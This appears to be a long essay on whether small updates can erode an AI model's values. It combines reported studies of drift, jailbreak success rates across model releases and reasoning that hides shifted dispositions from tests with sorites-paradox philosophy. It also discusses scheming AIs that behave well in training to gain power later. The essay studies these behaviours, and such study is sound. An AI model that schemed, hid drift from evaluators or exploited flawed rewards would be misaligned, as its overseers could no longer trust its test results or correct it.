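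The average change from reinforcement learning would therefore fall within a three-point tolerance, but the average change from supervised fine-tuning would not. Part of the difference may come from a penalty in the reinforcement learning runs for moving away from the original model. Elcock and colleagues also caution that reinforcement learning can cause deception and wider misalignment when a model finds ways to exploit flawed rewards. Rewards based on checking answers to mathematics problems are harder to exploit than, for example, rewards for answers that users like.

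After supervised fine-tuning, 28 of the 60 measures improved, 30 got worse and 2 stayed the same, with changes ranging from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18. On some measures, such as sycophancy, a model got worse early in training and then partly recovered. On others it kept getting worse. One model's instruction-following score was 7.4 points below the original at the first check and 11.8 points below at the last. The models' internal representations kept moving away from the original even while some of the behaviour recovered, so a recovered score is weak evidence that the earlier change has gone.

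Elcock and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the original model. In the two models they tested, the strongest penalty cut the average change from 4.7 to 2.3 points. It reduced improvements as well as losses, because it pulls a model back towards the original whether or not the original was better. There was only one round of training, so the original was also the previous version. The result therefore supports using an anchor but does not show which version should be the anchor over a longer series.

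### Successive releases

Laboratory fine-tuning may be a poor guide to commercial updates, because developers can test and correct a model before releasing it. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, compared eight commercial models, an older and a newer release from each of four families. They gave each model the same 726 prompts, written by specialists to provoke harmful responses, and had people rate the results.

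| Older and newer release | Successful attacks, older | Successful attacks, newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

GPT and Claude became easier to attack, while Pixtral and Qwen became harder. The sizes of the changes are uncertain because the paper's main text gives different figures for some of the older models. Those figures still show GPT and Claude getting worse and Pixtral getting better, but Qwen hardly changing. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. Their developers may have wanted this change in values, in which case part of the rise in successful attacks is a side effect of it.

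The study covers only two releases per family, so it cannot show that changes accumulate. A rise from 9 to 19 per cent could come from many small changes in one direction, a single large one, or a fluctuation that the next release reverses.

Changes in a model's safety can reverse from one generation to the next. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an evolutionary search to find attacks on several generations of Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time against Gemma 2, 34 per cent against Gemma 3 and 12 per cent against Gemma 4. There were only three runs per model, so the ranking of the generations is more reliable than the size of the differences. Attacks that produced harmful content in one generation did so only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of the time in another. Two generations with the same overall rate could therefore have quite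 different weaknesses, which a test that compared only the rates would miss.

Results for AI agents are similarly mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models. Its main measure of misalignment fell from the older model to the newer one in five pairs and rose in four, and several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

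*Do LLMs Have Values?* provides the best evidence of a steady trend over several releases. It found that the spread of values within the GPT, Qwen and Llama families narrowed from earlier generations to later ones, most clearly between GPT-2 and GPT-5. But a narrower spread means that a model's answers have become more consistent, which could happen without their centre moving. The centre did move when developers trained base models to follow instructions, though the direction varied from model to model.

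These comparisons count against the idea that values usually drift steadily from one major release to the next. They provide little evidence about the smaller updates in between, which most resemble those in the puzzle. Few studies measure a long series, even of major releases. *The Moving Target* (2026), which audits four open-source model families over three generations each, cites a study with just two points in time as its closest precedent.

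### What testers can detect

If updates can have small effects that add up, it matters how small an effect a test can detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures this by first comparing a model with itself. In this null test, the same model answers every question twice, so any difference between the two rounds is noise. On questions about self-interest, which test whether a model turns down resources or influence that its task does not require, the two rounds typically differed by about three points. The differences averaged close to zero, as they should.

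Kaplan then worked out the smallest shift the test would detect 80 per cent of the time. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, this was about three points for the steadiest combination of model and setting, and between 6.5 and 11 points for noisier ones. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

Even in the steadiest case, detecting a one-point fall 80 per cent of the time would therefore take about 300 questions. As in the earlier refusal example, a test too coarse to detect the change from a single update can still detect the total change across many updates if someone compares versions that are far enough apart.

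Averaging test results can also hide a large change in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice and tested seven tendencies. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points. Large effects in small preliminary runs tend to shrink, and with new questions the fall was 12 points, which was still a clear change. An average could just as easily hide the mixed gains and losses that Elcock and colleagues found.

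The most striking result concerns reasoning, the text some models write to work through a problem before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on sets of 6,000 medical answers, varying the share of harmful answers. The table shows the change in the self-interest score, in percentage points, relative to the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
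|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the answers showed no detectable change until 90 per cent of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced a steady decline. Measurements of the model's internal state matched the results with reasoning off. At 75 per cent harmful data, the reading for power-seeking had already moved 71 per cent of the way to its final value.

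In a separate experiment with the 75 per cent model, about 250 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences, were enough to hide most of the shift, reducing it from 21 points to 5. The model does not seem to have been concealing bad intentions, since fewer than 2 per cent of its replies contained misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it does not reason first, and that reasoning may also let its earlier safety training take effect.

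These were separate fine-tunes of one small model, not successive updates, and most used deliberately harmful data. They do not show that hidden changes build up in commercial systems, but they do show how a developer could be mistaken about which update mattered. Suppose a series of updates shifted the answers a model gives without reasoning, while the developer always tested it with reasoning on. The model could pass every test. If an operator later switched reasoning off to save money, the whole shift would appear at once, and the new setting would look like the cause.

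Test results also depend on which version of the model testers use for comparison. Kaplan's main comparisons use a model fine-tuned on correct advice, to separate the effect of harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general. This design is sensible for that purpose, but it leaves out any harm from training on the correct advice. With reasoning off, the model's refusal rate for harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower after that training than before. Kaplan treats this figure as exploratory because the comparison was unplanned. A developer who used the fine-tuned model as the starting point would not see this drop.

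Outside testers may not be able to choose which version they test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports audits of commercial models in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Between the last two audits, gemini-3.8-flash replaced gemini-3.7-flash under the same identifier. Of the models in the first audit, only OpenAI's was still available under its original identifier a year later.

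## Is it true that a small enough update never makes the difference?

Each update in the SafeAnchor series lowered the safety score only slightly. It is natural to say that no single change this small could have turned a model with the intended values into one without them. This is a tolerance principle, which treats whether a model "has the intended values" as unaffected by any one small change, as whether something is a "heap" seems to be. If the principle holds for every small update, no number of small updates can remove the intended values.

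### The argument in its long and short forms

Number the versions of an assistant from 0 to 1,000. Version 0 clearly has the intended values, version 1,000 clearly lacks them, and each version differs only slightly from the one before. This is a sorites series, which leads in small steps from a clear case of a term to a clear non-case. The long form of the argument has 1,001 premises:

- Version 0 has the intended values.
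- If version 0 has the intended values, so does version 1.
- If version 1 has the intended values, so does version 2.
- And so on, up to: if version 999 has the intended values, so does version 1,000.

It follows that version 1,000 has the intended values. The argument uses only modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". We apply it 1,000 times, using each conclusion as a premise in the next step.

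The short form replaces the 1,000 conditionals with the general premise that, for every n, if version n has the intended values, so does version n + 1. The argument then usually relies on mathematical induction, the rule that if the first item in a series has a property, and the next item has it whenever one item does, then every item has it. A finite series can also be handled without induction. We can recover the 1,000 conditionals by universal instantiation, the rule that what is true of every n is true of any particular n, and then apply modus ponens repeatedly to conclude that the last version has the intended values.

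Someone can resist the short argument by denying only its general premise, but to resist the long one they must find fault with at least one of 1,000 particular conditionals, each of which looks as plausible as the ones next to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a form of the paradox that argues against tolerance. Since version 0 has the intended values and version 1,000 lacks them, some version must be the first to lack them, and the update that produced it made the difference. This argument uses the least number principle, which is equivalent to induction: any non-empty collection of whole numbers from 0 upwards has a smallest member. Standard reasoning therefore leads from tolerance to an absurd conclusion, and also from the plain facts to the denial of tolerance.

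### Why closeness alone is harmless

The argument is about a property of individual versions. There is no paradox if a developer claims only that each version's values are close enough to those of the version before, because closeness is not transitive. The values of versions 0 and 1,000 can still be far apart.

In *Tolerant, Classical, Strict*, Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2012) separate two arguments that are easily confused. Both start with a line of people in which the first person is tall and each person looks about as tall as the next. The first argument concludes from this alone that the last person is tall, which does not follow in ordinary logic. The second also assumes the tolerance principle, that anyone who looks about as tall as a tall person is tall too, and with this premise the conclusion does follow.

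The harmless claim that each version's values are close to the previous version's can therefore lead a developer to paradox in two ways. One is to treat "close enough" as "the same". Sameness is transitive, so it would follow that version 1,000 has the same values as version 0. The other is to apply the tolerance principle to a property such as having the intended values.

Replacing that property with "is close enough to version 0" avoids the paradox only if the limit is a number. In the earlier refusal example, version 2 was within two points of version 0 and version 3 was not, so the third update made the difference and tolerance is false. If nobody has fixed a number, "close enough to version 0" is also vague, and the same argument applies to it as to "has the intended values".

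### Wright's reasons for tolerance

Wright (1975), in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates*, traced the appeal of tolerance to two assumptions about language, which he called the governing view. One is that speaking a language means following rules, as playing chess does. The other is that speakers can discover those rules by reflecting on how they learn words, what they use them for and how they would defend applying them. Wright argued that for many vague words, such reflection yields a rule against drawing any line, so their lack of a sharp boundary is not an oversight. On this view, anyone who said that a person passes from childhood to adolescence within a heartbeat would be misusing the word "child".

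Wright's later paper, *Further Reflections on the Sorites Paradox* (1987), lists five considerations of this kind, three of which concern human limits. People learn "red" from examples and apply it by looking, so its correct use cannot depend on differences that they could not remember, notice at a glance or point out to a learner. These reasons also apply to a user who judges an assistant by talking to it, since nobody can tell from a few conversations whether it gives the honest answer 90 or 88 per cent of the time. But when people apply a term using instruments, its correct use can depend on differences too small for them to perceive unaided. The three reasons therefore don't apply to a developer, who keeps records and can detect a small change by asking enough questions.

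Another of Wright's reasons is that some words, such as "adult", matter too much morally or socially for a tiny difference to decide whether they apply. This reason fits AI values better. Whether an assistant has the intended values affects whether a company should release it and whether people should rely on it, and a two-point change in candour seems too small to reverse those decisions. However, many countries grant adult rights on a particular birthday because officials need a line, even though nobody matures overnight. A developer may likewise refuse to release any version that gives the honest answer less than 85 per cent of the time. An update that lowers the rate from 86 to 84 per cent would then make the assistant fail. This threshold settles which versions pass the release test, but "has the intended values" remains as vague as before.

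Wright's remaining reason is that a word's boundary cannot fall where only someone who misunderstood the word would put it. If a developer intends its assistant to be "honest" or "careful", someone who placed the end of honesty between 84.1 and 84.0 per cent would seem to have misunderstood. But some intentions are absolute, such as that the assistant should never help anyone build a biological weapon. If it helps one person in a million after an update, it no longer meets that intention, however little the refusal rate has changed. Tolerance is therefore least plausible for values that developers state as prohibitions.

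Wright took the paradox as evidence against the governing view rather than concluding that tolerance is true. He argued that rules that both require and forbid the same use of a word cannot guide speakers, because people use vague words consistently enough to inform one another. By 1987 he applied this diagnosis to only a limited class of words, and attributed the belief that the paradox affects all vague language to a different, confused line of thought. His five considerations explain why it sounds wrong to draw a line at any particular update, but they do not show that no update crosses one.

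### The ways out

The boldest of the four broad responses to the argument is to accept its conclusion that version 1,000 has the intended values. But the argument also works backwards. Version 1,000 clearly lacks the intended values, and undoing one small update never restores them, so version 0 lacks them too. Anyone who accepts both arguments must say that every version both has and lacks the intended values. Michael Dummett came close to this view about words such as "red", concluding that the rules for using them are inconsistent.

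A second response is to deny the starting point and say that version 0 never had the intended values. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler responded this way to the paradox of the heap, arguing that there are no heaps. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, finds the same move in slippery slope arguments, which are meant to discredit a first step by showing that it leads to an absurd last one. In Asgeirsson's example, an opponent of abortion argues that if it is permissible at some early time, it is permissible just before birth, and concludes that it is not permissible at the early time either. But if tolerance justifies this conclusion, it equally justifies concluding that nothing is permissible.

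Asgeirsson adds that respectable slippery slope arguments rest on evidence about what is likely to happen once people accept the first step. For example, someone could object to a two-point fall in candour by arguing that a company that accepts it this month will probably accept another next month. This argument is a forecast about the company and doesn't rely on a tolerance principle.

Most philosophers reject the general premise instead. Epistemicists hold that one particular update made the difference, although nobody can know which. Supervaluationists hold that some update made the difference, although it is not true of any particular update that it did. On both views, two almost identical versions seem to end up on opposite sides of a line, which Nicholas Smith calls the jolt problem. *Tolerance and degrees of truth* (Cobreros, Égré and colleagues, 2022) explains that Smith replaces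 tolerance with a weaker principle, that claims about very similar things must be very close in truth. If truth comes in degrees, "this version has the intended values" could be completely true of version 0 and become a thousandth less true with each update.

The last option is to keep the general premise and change the logic.

### Strict-tolerant logic

Cobreros, Égré, David Ripley and Robert van Rooij accept the tolerance principle and give up the unlimited chaining of inferences. To see how their 2012 system works, ask someone to draw the best line they can through the series, and suppose they draw it just after version 500. Count each version as similar to itself and to its immediate neighbours. We can then define two further senses of having the intended values:

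- A version *strictly* has them if every version similar to it is on the good side of the line. This is true of versions 0 to 499.
- A version *tolerantly* has them if at least one version similar to it is on the good side. This is true of versions 0 to 501.

Versions 500 and 501 are the borderline cases. Each both tolerantly has and tolerantly lacks the intended values, because each is similar to a version on either side of the cutoff.

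An inference is valid in this logic if the conclusion is at least tolerantly true whenever the premises are strictly true. Each step down the series is valid, because if version n strictly has the intended values, then version n + 1 is on the good side of the line and so has them at least tolerantly. But suppose version 499 is the last that strictly has them. Versions 500 and 501 then have them only tolerantly, and version 502 does not have them in any sense. The steps can't always be chained, because a conclusion that is only tolerantly true can't serve as a premise for the next step.

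The tolerance principle is always tolerantly true, which is enough to make it a law of this logic. Adding it to the argument as a premise makes the argument valid, but the premise is not strictly true, so nobody has to accept the conclusion. According to Cobreros and colleagues, the principle is appealing because listeners interpret a sentence in the strongest sense in which it could be true. The principle could not be strictly true of a sorites series, so they interpret it in the tolerant sense and agree.

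The obvious objection is that reasoning depends on chaining. Dummett held that proof would be impossible without it, since people prove new results from old ones. The four philosophers reply with a proof procedure that covers exactly the valid inferences of their system. They also show that the logic agrees with classical logic on every argument that does not involve similarity (or, in the 2012 system, identity), so mathematicians could go on chaining their proofs together.

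This answers Dummett, but the surviving principle is weaker than it sounds. Although "small updates never make the difference" is a law of the logic, a developer could not use it as a premise in a safety case. A tester could approve version n + 1 because it resembles version n only if there were direct evidence that version n clearly has the intended values. If version n was itself approved only because it resembled version n − 1, that approval could not support the next one.

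The edges of the borderline region also raise a worry, since version 499 strictly has the intended values and version 500 does not. The 2012 paper deals only with vagueness in the original term and leaves the borderline cases sharply defined. In the 2022 paper, which uses three truth values, Cobreros and colleagues argue that these edges are not jolts. They read the middle value as "both true and false", so a borderline claim shares something with the true claims on one side and the false ones on the other. Smith objects that nothing can be very close to both truth and falsity. They answer that grey, taken as a whole region of shades, borders on both black and white. They concede that if the middle value meant "indeterminate" instead, neighbouring versions would demand different verdicts and the jolt would return.

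### Contextualism

Contextualists look at what happens when someone has to give verdicts, such as a reviewer who goes through the 1,001 versions in order and says whether each has the intended values. The reviewer starts with "yes" and must end with "no", so the verdict has to change somewhere. On Diana Raffman's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the change resembles the moment when an ambiguous drawing suddenly looks different. A reviewer who says "yes" to version 600 and "no" to version 601 would now say "no" to version 600 as well, so the reviewer never treats the two differently by the same standard.

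Raffman holds that the general premise is false but easy to confuse with the true claim that two neighbouring versions, considered together, either both have the intended values or both lack them. This claim about pairs does not support the conclusion of the sorites argument, which is about version 1,000 considered by itself.

Delia Graff Fara explains the same effect in terms of people's interests. Someone choosing a cherry tree for the yard gains little from distinguishing two trees of almost equal height. While the buyer is comparing them, they count as the same height for present purposes, so if one is tall, the other is too. On her account, "tall" has a sharp boundary at any given moment, but comparing two such trees moves the boundary so that it doesn't fall between them, and so nobody ever finds it.

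If people judge this way, whether human reviewers notice the loss of the intended values can depend on how a developer presents the versions. Reviewers who only ever see a version beside its predecessor will give both the same verdict every time, so they will never report the loss. Reviewers who see version 600 alone, or beside version 0, may well notice it.

Critics object that the paradox arises even without a reviewer. It concerns a series of candour rates, and whether a rate is high enough does not depend on the order in which anyone looks at the rates. A contextualist can reply that the general premise is false once we hold the standard fixed, and that shifts in the standard explain why it seemed true. This reply is fair, but it leaves open what the boundary is like under a fixed standard. Contextualists usually take the answer from another theory, such as epistemicism or supervaluationism.

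Jason Stanley raised a more technical objection to the view that vague words shift as "now" does. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", both must be tired at the same time. Stanley therefore restated the paradox in one long sentence: if this is a heap then that is too, if that is then so is the next, and so on. If "heap" worked like "now", it could not change its reference partway through the sentence. Raffman denies that vague words work like "now". She compares them to "big" in "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", where the standard changes although the speaker says the word only once.

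A limit of Fara's explanation that matters more for AI is that it only works if people comparing similar things always care more about saving effort than about finding the boundary. This may be true of a hurried reviewer, but a safety team that asks hundreds of extra questions to detect a one-point fall has decided that the distinction is worth the effort.

### Fragile values

Both approaches assume that tolerance is at least plausible for values. The fragility of value is the idea that slightly different goals can lead to very different outcomes if something powerful enough pursues them. If that idea is right, some tiny changes do make the difference.

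Carlsmith (2023) discusses this idea in *Scheming AIs* when asking whether an AI might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Such an AI would have to consider whether training will change its goals, and Carlsmith thinks it might tolerate small changes. For example, training might change an AI's goal from making as many paperclips as possible to making as many blue paperclips as possible. Judged by the original goal, the changed AI would waste some resources on paint but still make plenty of paperclips. People also mostly don't mind when books and friendships change their values a little. But Carlsmith notes a tension between this tolerance and the fragility of value, since extreme optimisation can greatly magnify a small difference between goals.

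*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* makes the worry precise. It defines one set of values as partially catastrophic for human values if, whatever the optimiser, the expected amount of human value eventually falls below a given level and stays there as optimising power grows.

A stock example is a change of sign. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a minus sign in front of a description of what we value is almost a one-bit change, and that optimising the result produces the worst possible outcome. But the change is small only in how little space it takes to write down. It reverses the system's preferences, and almost any test would reveal that.

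An update that barely shows in tests is a harder case for tolerance. Suppose an assistant rates possible plans from 0 to 100 and carries out the one it rates highest. After an update, it overrates one plan in a million by 1,000 points and rates the rest as before. The average rating rises by a thousandth of a point, and a test on 1,000 random plans has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the change. If the assistant chooses among 100 plans for each task, it will meet an overrated one about once in 10,000 tasks. If it searches ten million plans, it will almost certainly find one and carry it out.

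Small changes often have small effects even under strong optimisation. Suppose the old and new versions' ratings of any possible outcome differ by at most a small amount, e. The new version may then overrate its top choice by at most e and underrate the old version's top choice by at most e. Its choice is therefore at most 2e worse than the best available outcome by the old ratings, however hard it searches. Optimisation does serious damage only if the ratings differ greatly for some outcomes, even if they differ little for most.

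*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* reaches a similar result for errors that vary at random. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people aim at it.) The paper models optimisation as selecting for high values of the true goal plus an independent error. Optimising as hard as possible is safe if the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are extremely rare, but it is a mistake if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are less rare. The overrated plans in the example above have much the same effect as a heavy tail.

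Whether the tolerance principle is true therefore depends largely on what "small" means. If an update is small whenever its average effect on test results is small, the principle is false. A defender can reply that an update is small only if it changes little in every possible situation, which excludes an update that overrates even one plan by 1,000 points. That makes the principle much more plausible, but developers cannot test every possible situation, so they could not be sure that the principle applied to a given update.

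Fragility does not remove the paradox either. In the opening example, candour fell by two points at a time, and the puzzle arises even if no step causes a hidden disaster. Only an extreme form of fragility would resolve it, one on which even the slightest departure from the intended values is as bad as losing them. The boundary would then be sharp, because only a perfect match would count as having the intended values. But hardly any training process could produce a perfect match, so version 0 would almost certainly have lacked those values already.

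## Was there a last value-preserving update that nobody can identify?

Epistemicists think there was. They hold that vague words have sharp boundaries and that vagueness is our ignorance of where the boundaries lie. On this view, which Williamson defends in a 1994 book, a heap of sand stops being a heap when it loses one particular grain, though we can never know which. Sorensen (2001) accepts that the Buddha became fat in a single second.

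Suppose an assistant starts with 90 per cent candour and loses one point with each update, and its developer has set no limit on the total loss. After losing one point, the assistant clearly still has its original values, and after losing 60, it clearly doesn't. Epistemicists say there is an exact number of points, perhaps 15, that it can lose and still have the same values. If the number is 15, update 15 was the last to preserve them.

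Epistemicists accept the argument against tolerance given earlier: if version 0 has the original values and version 60 lacks them, some version was the first to lack them. The general premise of the sorites argument is therefore false. A review of Sorensen's *Vagueness and Contradiction* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as saying that belief in sharp boundaries requires only "lightweight common sense and textbook logic".

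### What the view keeps and what it costs

Epistemicists keep all of classical logic. On their view, every claim is true or false, and people can chain inferences about values as freely as inferences about numbers. Epistemicists can also treat doubt about a borderline case as ordinary uncertainty, which helps explain why people hedge. A reviewer may be unwilling to say that a version's values are the same, or that they have changed slightly, but willing to say that they are either the same or slightly changed. For an epistemicist, the hedged claim is more likely to be true than either half alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains, theories on which truth comes in degrees usually give an "either/or" claim the same degree of truth as its truer half, so on those theories hedging should gain nothing.

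Epistemicism requires believing that the cut-offs exist. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says that epistemicists must justify this belief and explain why we cannot locate the cut-offs. *Epistemicism and the Sorites Paradox* (2019) adds that they must explain how vagueness differs from other ignorance, since not knowing how many grains of sand are on a given beach doesn't make the number vague.

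Some critics think competent speakers already know there are no such boundaries. Hartry Field denies that a rational person can fear having just passed the threshold into being old. The encyclopedia offers a reply based on betting. Suppose someone bets, for each of the 60 updates, that the values were not lost at that update. If the values were there at the start and gone at the end, one of those bets must lose, so the person should not be completely confident in all of them. This reply works only if the loss happened at some particular update. A critic who denies that can say nobody could ever settle the bets.

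Watson (2026), in *Vagueness*, tries to make the view easier to accept by arguing that intuition supports only a generic principle, such as that speeds slightly different from a fast one are still fast. Like "dogs bark", the principle allows exceptions, so it doesn't lead to a paradox. For the same reason, it can't justify approving any particular update, which might be an exception.

Watson also denies that vague words must have sharp borderlines. The cases to which a word applies may be scattered along the scale, so that 14.2 points of drift is within bounds, 14.3 is not, and 14.4 is within bounds again. Every claim would still be true or false. In a finite series, however, some version would be the first to lack the original values, even if a later version had them again.

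### Margin for error

Williamson explains our ignorance by a margin for error principle, under which we cannot know that a version is within bounds if it is too similar to tell apart from one that is out of bounds.

Suppose the true boundary is at 15 points of drift and a reviewer cannot tell apart versions that differ by 3 points or less. The reviewer looks at a version with 14 points of drift and correctly says that its values are the same. But the reviewer could just as easily have said this of a version with 16 points, and would then have been wrong. The correct answer was lucky, so it was not knowledge. This problem does not arise at 12 points, because every version the reviewer could confuse with that one has at most 15. If nothing else prevents it, the reviewer can know that drift is within bounds when it is 12 points or less.

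A test that measured drift exactly would stop the reviewer from confusing 14 points with 16, but it would not reveal the boundary. To explain why, Williamson adds that a vague sentence could easily have had a slightly different meaning, an idea Yli-Vakkuri (2016) discusses. If people had used "same values" a little more strictly, the boundary might have been at 13 points. The reviewer would not have noticed the difference and would still have said, falsely, that a version with 14 points of drift had the same values. The margin therefore applies to the position of the boundary as well as to the measurement of drift.

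Sorensen has a different explanation. He holds that a borderline claim is either true or false but that nothing in the world makes it so, which is why investigators cannot find out which it is. Jago (2013), in *The Problem with Truthmaker-Gap Epistemicism*, argues that this view is incompatible with vagueness about which cases are borderline, and that such vagueness very probably exists.

According to Raffman and Hyde, in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, Williamson holds that the margin for error principle produces no paradox, even though it closely resembles the tolerance principle. We can apply the tolerance principle repeatedly because each conclusion, that a version is within bounds, is the premise for the next step. Under the margin for error principle, if we *know* that 12 points is within bounds, then 15 points is within bounds. But the principle doesn't imply that we know 15 points is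 within bounds, and we would need to know that to apply it again.

### Knowing that one knows

Knowing that one knows something requires a further margin. If that margin is 3 points, a developer knows that it knows a given drift is within bounds only if it also knows that a drift up to 3 points larger is within bounds. The developer knows that drift is within bounds only up to 12 points, so it knows that it knows this only up to 9 points.

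| What holds of an amount of drift | Up to |
|---|---|
| It is within bounds | 15 points |
| The developer can know this | 12 points |
| The developer can know that it knows | 9 points |
| The developer can know that it knows that it knows | 6 points |

One more level brings the limit down to 3 points, and after that only an assistant with no drift at all is left.

Some philosophers accept the KK principle, that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Together with a known margin, this would bring the paradox back:

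1. The developer knows that zero drift is within bounds.
2. By the KK principle, it knows that it knows this.
3. It also knows the margin principle, so it knows that if it knows that zero drift is within bounds, then 3 points is within bounds.
4. It puts these together and comes to know that 3 points is within bounds.

Repeating the steps gives 6 points, then 9, and eventually 60. Williamson therefore rejects the KK principle. In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) shows that, in a standard kind of model, the principle holds exactly when a certain relation between situations is transitive. Situation A has this relation to situation B if someone in A might, for all they know, be in B. The relation is not transitive for people who cannot tell very similar things apart. Someone might be unable to tell a boundary at 15 points from one at 12, or one at 12 from one at 9, but able to rule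 out 9 when the boundary is really at 15.

The same paper shows that people can know something even though their evidence makes it unlikely that they know it. Suppose that the boundary is a whole number of points, that it is at 15, and that the developer's evidence leaves seven equally likely positions, from 12 to 18. The developer then knows that the boundary is in that range. But if the boundary were at 16, the developer could rule out only positions outside 13 to 19, so it would not know that the boundary was at most 18. The developer knows that the boundary is between 12 and 18 only if it is at exactly 15, so on the developer's own evidence, the chance that it has this knowledge is one in seven. An auditor who demands proof that a developer knows that it knows will therefore reject some claims that the developer does know to be true.

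The even steps of 3 points are a simplification, because a real developer would not know the exact width of its margin. Critics also question the principle itself. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that it does not cover all inexact knowledge, because Williamson's argument fails when the quantity is the same in all the close cases. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, argues that margins describe what someone learns from an inexact observation, not everything the person knows. If so, the table might be right about what a single look at the assistant can establish but underestimate what a developer with other information can know. Dai (2026) argued in a conference talk that the principle assumes a gradualness that does not fit the empirical data.

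### Test error and the unknown boundary

A developer who cannot tell whether an AI's values have been preserved may not know how far they have drifted, or may not know how much drift is allowed. More testing helps only with the first problem.

Suppose a new version gives the honest answer in 76 per cent of 1,000 test conversations, and treat the original 90 per cent as exact. The estimated drift is 14 points, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 100,000 conversations, the margin shrinks to about a quarter of a point. The developer can be confident that the drift is close to 14 points, but still doesn't know whether 14 points is too much.

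The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. A relative borderline case is one that a particular method cannot settle, while an absolute one is a case that no possible method could settle. Murder inquiries, for example, sometimes stalled on a relative borderline case because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints.

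It is easy to give up too soon on a question that seems to have no exact answer. A snake's tail, for example, begins where its rib cage ends. A developer who blames vagueness for an unclear result may have asked too few questions, as Kaplan's measurements of the smallest detectable shift suggest. The opposite mistake is to keep paying for more conversations when the drift is already clear and only the location of the boundary is uncertain.

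A survey could give some evidence of where the boundary is. If nearly all users regard an assistant with 8 points of drift as having the same values, the boundary is probably not below 8. But users would disagree about the middle of the range, and epistemicists admit that nobody knows how to calculate a boundary from such disagreement.

### Choosing under an unknown boundary

A developer can still make decisions without knowing where the boundary is. Suppose it thinks the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20 points of drift, and the assistant has already drifted 10 points. The next one-point update has a 0.1 probability of crossing the boundary, because it does so only if the boundary lies between 10 and 11. If crossing would cause a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $1 million, so the update is worth making only if its benefits exceed $1 million.

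Now suppose the assistant has drifted 15 points and still has its original values. The boundary must then lie between 15 and 20 points, so the next update has a 0.2 probability of crossing it and is worth making only if its benefit exceeds $2 million.

On the epistemicist view, though, nobody can tell the developer that the values are still there at 15 points, so there is an even chance that the developer has already crossed the boundary. The chance that the next update crosses it is still 0.1, because that chance is 0.2 if the values are still there and zero if they are gone.

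| Drift so far | Chance that the values are already lost | Chance that the next update loses them | The same chance if they are still preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 12 points | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 15 points | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 18 points | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A developer at 15 points now also has to consider going back. It might miss this if it looked only at the third column and concluded that nothing had become more dangerous since 10 points. If restoring the version with 10 points of drift would undo the loss, doing so has an expected value of $5 million, minus any benefits from the later updates.

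Making the updates smaller does not avoid the problem. An update of a tenth of a point has a 1 per cent chance of crossing the boundary, which a busy team might reasonably ignore once, but a hundred such updates take the assistant from 10 points to 20 and are certain to cross it. The encyclopedia makes the same point about the day on which someone stops being a child. The probability that it is any particular day is usually negligible, but rounding all these probabilities down to zero leads to a contradiction.

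Stephen Schiffer objects to using ordinary probabilities for vague claims. He thinks that if Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, we should be just as confident that he is both as we are of each claim alone. Under the ordinary rules, two independent claims with a probability of 0.5 each have only a 0.25 chance of both being true. If Schiffer is right, the developer's 0.1 may not be a probability it can multiply by a loss. But his proposal has trouble with claims that mix vague and precise parts. Adding that Donald has an even number of hairs should make us less confident, since that part is precise.

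Another difficulty is that the example places the whole loss at the boundary. This makes sense if something depends on whether the values count as "the same", as when a contract promises customers an assistant with the same values. Otherwise, a fall in candour from 75 to 74 per cent probably does about as much harm as the fall from 76 to 75. The exact position of the boundary then hardly matters, and the developer should weigh the harm of each further one-point fall directly.

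### What could fix the line?

The main objection to epistemicism is that words get their meanings from use, and nothing in how people use "same values" seems able to set a boundary at 15 points rather than 14 or 16. People don't apply the phrase that exactly, and they disagree about the middle cases.

Williamson replies that meaning can depend on use even if nobody can work out how. He holds that any difference in meaning requires some difference in use, but that the relation is as hard to predict as long-term weather. He thinks it unfair to demand that epistemicists alone calculate exactly what a vague word applies to, since no theory of meaning lets us do that. Diana Raffman finds this account too mysterious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites, she argues that the relation would have to be unknowable, not merely unknown, because we could recognise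 the right one only by checking that it gave the right boundaries.

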